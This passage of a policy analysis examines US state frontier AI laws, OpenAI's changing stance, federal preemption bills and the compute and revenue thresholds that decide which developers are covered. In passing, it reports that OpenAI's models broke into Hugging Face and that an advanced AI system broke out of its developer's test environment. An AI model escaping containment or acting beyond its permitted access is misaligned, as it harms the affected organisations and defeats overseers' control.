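| Claim | OpenAI's letters of 2024 and 2025 | Its essays of July and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
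| Overtaking | State rules would slow innovation and weaken the US lead | Differing state laws would slow US developers; strong safeguards support American leadership |
| Unbound-rival | Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit | Absent |
| Relocation | Engineers and startups would leave California | No warning about leaving a state; federal rules should avoid "driving innovation overseas" |
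| Withdrawal | Quoted a warning that companies might not release models in California | Absent |
| Patchwork | One federal standard should replace differing state rules | States should copy one another until Congress acts |

OpenAI still objected to a patchwork of state laws in 2026, but it now wanted other states to follow California, New York and Illinois. In 2025 it had wanted California to align its rules with federal and global standards. Lehane still warned of "policy creep" if states kept adding provisions, yet he counted Illinois's audit requirement, which neither earlier state had adopted, among the essential elements. He gave no clear test for telling a useful addition from policy creep, so it is hard to know which future state laws OpenAI would accept.

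OpenAI also still wanted American leadership. In July Lehane argued that a national standard would help the United States shape a global framework, and he repeated chief executive Sam Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would share the technology with countries and companies that follow its rules. Neither essay mentions China. Lehane raises his worry about innovation moving overseas in a passage about federal law, where he argues that safety rules should not become a way to restrict open-weight models.

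Lehane's argument changed most on foreign competition, which in 2025 he had used as a reason for California to hold back. In September 2026 he wrote that models developed around the world would "increasingly approach today's frontier", and treated this as a reason to put safeguards in place quickly. He thought compatible international standards would be necessary, but didn't say whether American developers should still slow down if Chinese ones refused.

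### Why OpenAI may have changed

OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May 2026, before its models broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in cannot explain the company's support for the bill. It probably explains some of what OpenAI did afterward. The notice duty that the company sought in California would cover almost exactly what happened to Hugging Face. By September, OpenAI also had a reason to look cooperative, because California's attorney general had opened an investigation into the incident.

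Lehane said OpenAI was endorsing bills it had previously declined to support because AI capabilities were rising. He cited OpenAI's Astra model and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. This explanation is believable and fits the company's growing demands over the summer. But more capable models raise the stakes of a race with China as well as the danger of an accident. Rising capabilities strengthen OpenAI's reason to want safeguards but don't show that safeguards would delay its work any less, so OpenAI could have changed its priorities while still worrying about China.

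The prospect of a federal law better explains the May endorsement. OpenAI had wanted national rules since at least 2024, and Lehane wrote in July that Congress could agree on one national standard more easily if it drew on laws the states had already passed. If Congress is likely to borrow from state laws, a company has good reason to help write them. Schweikert also reported that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois to help create a "de facto" national standard. This would mean that OpenAI changed its tactics more than its goal. The prospect of a federal law doesn't fully explain the September endorsements, though, because a law on gene synthesis or children's chatbots does little to make frontier rules consistent.

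### Whether the rules protect incumbents

A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI supports rules that it can afford and its smaller competitors can't. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* made this argument about the company's federal proposals, reporting that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to "build a department" to comply. It also noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, which suggests that the company is selective about the state action it welcomes.

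Bos similarly argued against SB 315 that large incumbents could absorb compliance costs more easily than startups. This argument fails as a criticism of the audit, because the audit applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lehane likewise asked Congress to limit its requirements to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

The argument is stronger for companies just above the threshold. If an audit and the related staff cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a developer earning $600 million but 0.015% for one earning $20 billion. The smaller company would also have little time to prepare, since the audit duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. So the rule favors the biggest companies somewhat, but 0.5% of revenue is unlikely to keep out a serious competitor when training a single model can cost far more.

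If OpenAI's motive was to protect incumbents, compliance must cost the company very little, which undercuts the claim that the law would help China overtake the United States. An opponent could still argue that the United States needs new challengers as well as its current leaders. That argument would need evidence that the law stops promising companies from growing past $500 million in revenue, and Bos offered none.

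OpenAI's earlier warnings could still be correct despite its reversal, because its change of position does not affect how much delay a law causes or how large the American lead is. Opposing SB 1047 and supporting SB 315 could also be consistent, since SB 1047 would have banned some releases and SB 315 does not. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is harder to reconcile with its 2025 letter, because SB 315 imposes much the same duties that California was considering then and adds a yearly audit from 2028.

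The endorsement is more informative about the burden of compliance. OpenAI would have to comply with SB 315 and knows better than any legislator how much work that involves, so it would have had little reason to support the bill if it expected to lose its lead over Chinese competitors as a result. That inference is weaker for other developers, especially those with far less revenue. It also depends on OpenAI having judged the burden correctly, and its record of predictions about state laws is a reason for caution. Lehane explained why more capable models needed stronger safeguards, but he never explained why Chinese companies would no longer benefit from ignoring those safeguards.

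## Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could settle the dispute over state frontier laws by replacing or forbidding them. Since early 2025, politicians and companies who want this have tried a ten-year moratorium, an addition to the annual defense bill, an executive order and several bills that combine federal safety duties with limits on the states. Congress had passed none of the legislation by early December 2026. Supporters of almost every attempt invoked China or a race with unnamed rivals, but the harms they described in any detail were mostly domestic.

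### OpenAI's request and the Senate hearing

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI strategy. It argued that DeepSeek showed the American lead over China was narrow and shrinking. It proposed that the federal government shield developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation on safety and security, partly to offset any advantage China might gain from American companies having to comply with burdensome state laws. No state had enacted a frontier AI law by then, so OpenAI was predicting this burden. Lehane made the same argument about China to Newsom five months later.

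On May 8, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, and asked for a single, light federal framework. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that the United States would beat China by out-innovating it and that European-style regulation would get in the way. A single demanding federal law would resolve Altman's complaint about differing state rules but worsen Cruz's complaint about heavy regulation.

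Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the same hearing that the contest with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If he was right, a short delay to one release matters less than price, availability and trust, and a published safety framework might even help an American company sell abroad.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first serious attempt in the large tax and budget bill they passed by one vote in May 2025. Their provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models and automated decision systems, without setting a federal rule in their place. Senate rules require such budget bills to concern money, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that favors AI regulation, concluded that either version could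 reach far beyond frontier safety, to state laws on consumer protection, children's online safety, government use of AI, transparency and the harms of AI-generated content.

That breadth was a major reason the proposal failed. Cruz and other supporters argued that the United States couldn't win a race with China under dozens of state regimes. But their argument concerned companies building advanced models, while the ban also covered laws about deepfakes and chatbots for children. A senator could accept Cruz's argument about China and still oppose blocking state laws that protect children.

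Several Republicans took roughly that view, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, agreed and asked Senate leaders to drop the ban. The governors also had a reason unrelated to AI, since the provision would have taken a power away from them and given them nothing in return.

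On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes its collapse to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* notes that Cruz himself voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn for a five-year ban fell apart. In his floor speech, his list of those who hated the moratorium included China but left out the Republican governors.

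The vote came less than three weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and while SB 53 was still in the California Assembly. If the House version had become law, neither state could have enforced its act until 2035.

### Trump's post and the defense bill

That November, President Trump revived the idea. In a social media post, he called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warned that without it China would "easily catch us" in the AI race. Few officials have said so plainly that state laws would let China catch up, but Trump didn't explain how. Axios quoted him describing other problems, including a threat to investment and states' attempts to "embed DEI ideology into AI models", a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion policies.

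Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was by then trying to add preemption to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as essential. An argument about China should have been most persuasive there, but congressional leaders left preemption out of the final bill. Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri still wanted states to be able to protect children from chatbots, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida came out against the plan on the day of Trump's post.

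### What the executive order names as harm

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, days after the defense bill attempt failed. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) described it as aimed at preempting state regulation. An executive order can only direct federal agencies, not repeal state laws. This one directs them to sue states, withhold money from them and draft national rules.

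In his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump writes that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He does not name China, but TechSpot reported that the administration justified the order partly by the need to protect the American lead over China.

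He then argues that state regulation creates 50 different regimes that make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", increasingly forces companies to build ideological bias into their models, and sometimes reaches beyond state borders and interferes with interstate commerce. He uses the race to convey urgency but doesn't explain how it is connected to these harms. Even all three together would not necessarily give a Chinese developer an advantage, and a state law could badly delay American developers without causing any of them.

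The list also fits frontier safety laws poorly. All three enacted laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes most start-ups. They don't regulate how a model treats race or sex. Only the point about state borders clearly applies to them, and that is a constitutional question. California was the only state with a frontier law on the day Trump signed, so developers did not face 50 regimes for frontier safety.

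Colorado's law is the only one Trump names. It concerns discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring, and he writes that it may force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. An earlier, leaked draft also criticized SB 53, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It isn't clear why the White House removed the criticism, but SB 53 would have been a poor example of ideological bias. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's AI policy, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". SB 53, which is about publishing safety frameworks, looks closer to the protections.

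Agencies could still use the order against frontier laws. The order told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so a hostile official could try to put it in that category. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Trump promised that the legislation he wanted would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI, but frontier safety was not among them.

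### What the agencies did

The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, in a one-page memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo quotes the order's sentences on American dominance and the patchwork of 50 regimes but omits its sentence about adversaries. The omission is understandable in a memo about lawsuits, because competition with China would not give a court the constitutional or statutory grounds it needs to strike down a state law.

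The department's first known case came in April, when it moved to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's 2024 AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because it requires companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In the press release, Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division, said that American success in the AI race depended on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption across sectors". The equal protection claim does not depend on competition with China. Colorado has since repealed the 2024 law and adopted a narrower one for 2027, according to AI CERTs, a training company.

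The department is not known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. An equal protection claim would be hard to make against these laws because they contain no rules about protected groups. LawAI, a legal research institute, expected the task force to argue that some state laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The second argument is weak against frontier laws as long as there are no comparable federal rules.

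Accounts differ on whether the Commerce Department published its evaluation, which was due on March 11. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* states that the department published it that day and named both Colorado's law and SB 53. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, wrote in June that the department had still not published it. The foundation is more likely to be right, because no official copy is known and the wiki may have given the deadline as the publication date. Before the deadline, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the evaluation would guide the task force, and two House Republicans asked the department in February to include the RAISE Act.

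If there is no list, much of the order has had no effect. States were to lose broadband money if Commerce identified their laws, and the FCC's deadline for starting work on a national disclosure standard runs from the list's publication. The threat may still have discouraged some legislatures, but New York signed its amendments in March and Illinois passed SB 315 in May.

### The patchwork claim at its strongest

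Supporters of all these efforts relied on the patchwork claim more than any other, and the claim is stronger than the slogan about 50 regimes suggests.

A developer can't easily train one version of a model for Illinois and another for Texas, so each state's rules about development apply to the same model, and the strictest rule tends to govern it everywhere. Illinois has less than 4% of the country's population, but from 2028 its audit requirement will shape how large developers work nationwide, including in the 49 states whose residents didn't vote for the legislators who chose it.

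Even when the definitions match, three state agencies may interpret them differently. A company that discovers a serious incident will have to report it to each agency within days, while it is still working out what happened. An early statement to New York that turns out to be wrong could become evidence in California. Each state can impose its own fine for the same failure. New York's new office can also add reporting duties by regulation, and the next state to pass a law may not copy the first three. CSIS found that states still define important terms differently and differ over what a law should cover, and that such details have often held up legislation.

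A patchwork of state laws could also help China directly. Illinois's audits carry a risk of leaks, and that risk grows with every state that demands its own audits or confidential reports, because each office holding such material is another target for foreign intelligence services. A single federal agency with experience of classified information would probably protect this material better than a growing number of state offices and private auditors. Opponents of the state laws have paid surprisingly little attention to this argument, although it links the patchwork to China through a mechanism that researchers could investigate.

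How much extra work duplication creates depends on whether later states copy earlier ones. Suppose the first law takes a company 5,000 hours of staff time. If nine more states copy it closely, adding 500 hours each, the total is 9,500 hours. If the nine write different requirements, adding 4,000 hours each, the total is 41,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year. A company with revenue above $500 million can afford 20 people. The work would delay a model only if it took time from the specialists who test models for dangerous capabilities. That is possible, because those specialists are scarce and would have to write or check many of the documents.

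### From minimal burden to emergency powers

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. According to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* (2026), the four-page document is based on the argument that a patchwork of local laws could crush innovation. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). The National Governors Association's *In Summary* presents the framework as a continuation of the December order, which sought a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

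On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more demanding proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, turning their main duties into national ones. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. They would also have to hire verification organizations, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Illinois's auditors will have an easier task, mainly checking whether a company follows its own framework.

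In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office gave two examples of laws that would be overridden: a California law requiring published summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

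Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). But the draft kept the duties in the three frontier laws and added federal verification. Her warning therefore makes sense only if differences between the states cause most of the delay, and she gave no evidence that they do.

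Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption. They warned that it would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

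On July 23 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, and by September it was before two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its narrower preemption clause would override state rules for developers on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan later wrote that this change had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. The clause still covers most of what the frontier laws do, and the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three of those laws as its targets. The summary does not mention a three-year expiry.

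The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves some doubt about whether it overrides state laws already in force. It provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they predate the federal act. The sponsors evidently intended to override SB 53, since they listed it as a target, but a court would start with the text.

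The bill's emergency power matters more to the overtaking claim. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the two in succession could stop a developer for more than four months. The secretary could renew the final order on a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing and then go to court. None of the three state laws gives anyone a comparable power, so by the logic of the overtaking claim, the federal bill is a greater danger to the American lead than the laws it would displace. A supporter could reasonably answer that the secretary would rarely use the power, and that pausing a model on the verge of causing a catastrophe is worth losing some time to China.

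Houchin seems to have moved toward that answer. Seven weeks after her warning about China, she pointed out in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's test environment. She said innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

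Cruz's position changed as well. In May 2025 he had offered states nothing in place of the laws he wanted to suspend. By September 2026 he was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill that would override state AI laws, make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the talks, which relied on unnamed aides and others close to the negotiations. The bill resembled SB 1047 in that law's most contested feature, the ban on dangerous releases.

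### A floor or a ceiling

A federal floor sets minimum requirements that every developer must meet and states may exceed, while a federal ceiling limits what states may require. The 2025 moratorium was a ceiling with no federal duties for developers. The FRONTIER Act would be both a floor and a ceiling on the subjects it covers, because states could neither excuse developers from the federal duties nor add duties of their own.

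The November proposal, the SAFE AI Act, took the other approach. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of it on November 19. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". None of the three mentioned China.

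| Proposal in 2026 | Power to stop a model | Effect on state frontier laws | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Injunctions against developers that don't comply | Overrides state rules on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Emergency orders of 45 and then 90 days | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Referred to House committees |
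| Senate negotiations (September) | Government could block unsafe releases, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | No published text |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Emergency authority over models that pose serious and immediate danger | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Published outline |

The claim that state laws form a burdensome patchwork supports a federal ceiling, which would stop states from requiring more than federal law does. A federal floor would set a minimum without replacing the existing state laws, so a developer that now has three sets of duties could end up with four. Congress could reduce the overlap by letting a single report satisfy every government, but states could still add requirements.

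The overtaking claim depends on how strict the rules are, not on who writes them. A federal floor that copied SB 53 would take large developers almost no extra time, even if Illinois kept its audit, but a federal ceiling that let an official halt a model for months could delay them a great deal. The claim therefore supports a low ceiling, which the moratorium offered and the White House's phrase "minimally burdensome" suggests. It does not support the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders or the power to block releases, which senators were discussing.

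The claim that state laws leave Chinese rivals unbound supports federal action for a different reason. The federal government can use trade restrictions and sanctions against a foreign company that ignores its rules, while a state attorney general has far weaker tools. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese developer that sold models to Americans could have duties under it. This is a good reason for Congress to act, but it supports a federal minimum that states can exceed as much as it supports a federal limit on what states can require. Forbidding Illinois to require audits would not bring a developer in Hangzhou under American law.

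*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard now has a better chance. Axios reported in June that a Democratic House would probably build on the party's own framework instead of Trahan's agreement with Obernolte. Under divided government, Trump can veto a federal minimum standard that leaves California's law in force, and Democrats can refuse to pass a standard that overrides it.

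## Which developers the thresholds cover

Under the three enacted laws, a company has no duties unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it avoids most of them unless it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Very few companies anywhere meet both thresholds, and all those known to do so are American. Opponents of state AI laws have nonetheless often presented startups as the main victims. More than 130 founders signed a letter against SB 1047, and Trump said in his executive order that state rules were especially hard on new companies.

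### The two tests

The first test is the number of computing operations used to train the model. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes. New York adopted California's definition in its final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Illinois uses the same threshold.

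The second test is whether the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. A small laboratory that Google owned outright would therefore have a large developer's duties as soon as it began training a frontier model, but one in which Google held a minority stake without control would not. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer in 2027.

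A developer that meets only the first test has lighter duties, mainly to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, which it could assemble in a day.

Most AI startups don't meet the first test because they build on models that other companies trained. Companies that only use, host or build applications on such models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The coding startup Cursor, for instance, took on no duty merely by using the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, a use Fortune (2026) reported.

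SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, but its second test was a training cost above $100 million. At 2024 prices, the two tests would have covered much the same models. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost about $69 million, and its developer would have had no duties under SB 1047 but would still be a frontier developer under SB 53.

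The newer laws therefore cover some cheaper models but exempt companies with little revenue from the heavier duties. A company with a $150 million model and no sales would have had every duty in SB 1047, but it would have only the light duties in the newer laws. Safe Superintelligence, a startup without revenue that New York's original bill might have covered in full, is probably in this position.

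SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's separate rule for costly fine-tuning. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, a company that added 4 × 10^25 operations to someone else's frontier model would not qualify, because its own computing would fall below the threshold. The text is slightly ambiguous because a model's total includes the original training run, but very few startups could afford fine-tuning on that scale.

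### Estimating the computation

Developers of the largest closed models rarely publish how much computation they used. Outsiders estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, often a short word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

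A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is close to this example, used 3.8 × 10^25. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10^26 and pass the threshold.

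The word "active" matters because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Using the total in the formula would give an answer about 27 times too high.

In 2025, opponents of state laws often cited the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about one-thirtieth of the threshold. Moonshot's 2025 model used a similar amount of training compute, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Newer models are larger. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for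 the Pro version, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

The number of tokens used to train Kimi K3 is unconfirmed. If Moonshot used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did, training K3 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
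| First example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Second example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |

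These figures are somewhat low because the formula leaves out later training, which SB 53 counts, and the extra computation needed to process very long texts. But for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to reach the threshold, its later training would have had to use more than nine times as much computation as its main training run.

Some developers are getting similar results from even smaller models. DeepSeek found that the base version of a model it described in September, which has at most 16 billion active parameters, performed about as well as the base version of V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)). A developer would need to train a model of that size on more than a quadrillion tokens to reach the threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters that ranks first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent tests. Reaching the threshold with that model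 would take about 725 trillion tokens.

### Who passes both tests

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models includes 33 trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below it, at 6.4 × 10^25. The list includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without a figure.

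OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since then. The largest known training run as of July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations (Epoch AI), but models without published figures may also be above the threshold. A company's spending and its conduct under the laws are better evidence of whether it is above the threshold now.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the illustrative price of $139 million per run, that would pay for about 70 training runs at the threshold, though much of the money presumably goes to running models for customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks of the kind that SB 53 requires. Some had such policies before the law, so the frameworks don't prove that these companies meet the compute threshold,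 but none of them is known to have said that it is exempt.

All five also pass the revenue test. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so it would pass even if its own revenue were too low, because affiliates' revenue counts. Other large American companies pass the revenue test but are not known to have trained a frontier model of their own. The 2025 list puts Nvidia's largest model at 1.8 × 10^25 and has none from Microsoft or Amazon.

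No European developer is known to pass both tests. The best-known one, Mistral in Paris, trained Mistral Large 2 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It has released newer models since, and its current revenue is uncertain.

| Developer | Highest available estimate | Revenue above $500 million | Probable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Yes, with affiliates | Passes both |
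| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Yes | Passes both |
| OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Yes | Newer models almost certainly pass |
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Yes | Newer models almost certainly pass |
| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) | Yes | Newer models probably pass |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Uncertain | Not known to pass either |
| ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) | Yes | Passes on revenue only, as far as is known |
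| Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) | Yes | Passes on revenue only, as far as is known |
| Z.ai | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | Uncertain | Not known to pass either |
| Moonshot | 2.1 × 10^25 (Kimi K3, assumed tokens) | Probably not yet | Probably passes neither |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Uncertain | Fails on compute |

If this count is roughly right, the heavier duties fall on about five of the richest companies in the industry. That is strong evidence against the claim that the laws burden startups directly. The large developers could still pass their costs on to startups that buy access to their models. But if compliance cost Anthropic $10 million a year, that would be about 0.025% of the nearly $40 billion a year it now spends on computing, too little to noticeably affect prices.

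### Chinese developers on paper

The thresholds that exempt American startups also seem to exempt every well-known Chinese developer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei are far above the revenue threshold, but their models on Epoch AI's 2025 list are all well below the compute threshold. The highest estimate for any Chinese model on the list is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, for GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Epoch AI inferred some of its figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own tests. An error of that size would still leave GLM-4-Plus below the compute threshold.

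The main uncertainty is whether the thresholds cover any of the large Chinese companies. These companies can afford a training run above 10^26 operations, and one of them may have completed such a run since mid-2025 without publishing the details.

The smaller, specialized developers may fail both tests. Fortune reported that Moonshot's financial adviser put the company's annual recurring revenue above $200 million around the time of a funding round in May 2026. That figure is a projection from current subscriptions and contracts, while the laws use actual revenue over a calendar year. Kimi K3 may have raised Moonshot's revenue considerably. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that demand was high enough that Moonshot paused new subscriptions for lack of computing power. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, but an investor's revenue would count only if that investor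 controlled the company. The affiliate rule could matter more for DeepSeek, whose founder also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. If he controls both companies, the fund's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's total.

These estimates give some support to the claim that state laws leave Chinese rivals unbound, but for a different reason than Lehane gave. He predicted that Chinese companies would ignore the laws. If the estimates are right, the laws don't cover Moonshot, so it can sell access to Kimi K3 in San Francisco without publishing a safety framework and break no frontier law, even though the model ranks in the top three on the company's own benchmarks. Whether a state could enforce its law against a Chinese developer that did meet the thresholds is a separate problem.

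The rule would equally exempt an American company with a model of the same size. It benefits developers that get strong results from relatively little computation, as many Chinese developers have had to do. Anthropic has spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also describes how laboratories with less computing power copy the leaders' innovations and train on data that the leaders' models generate.

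David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, cited Kimi K3's performance in a post arguing against heavy regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interpreted the post as a warning that the United States was building "approval gates that Beijing will never walk through". Axios presented it as a reply to Anthropic's proposal that the federal government be able to block unsafe releases. The argument applies less to the state laws, which require no such approval. Still, the example shows that a compute threshold can exclude a model that competes with the ones it covers.

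New York's original bill might have covered more of these models, because it had a separate rule for models distilled from larger ones. Hochul's rewrite dropped that rule.

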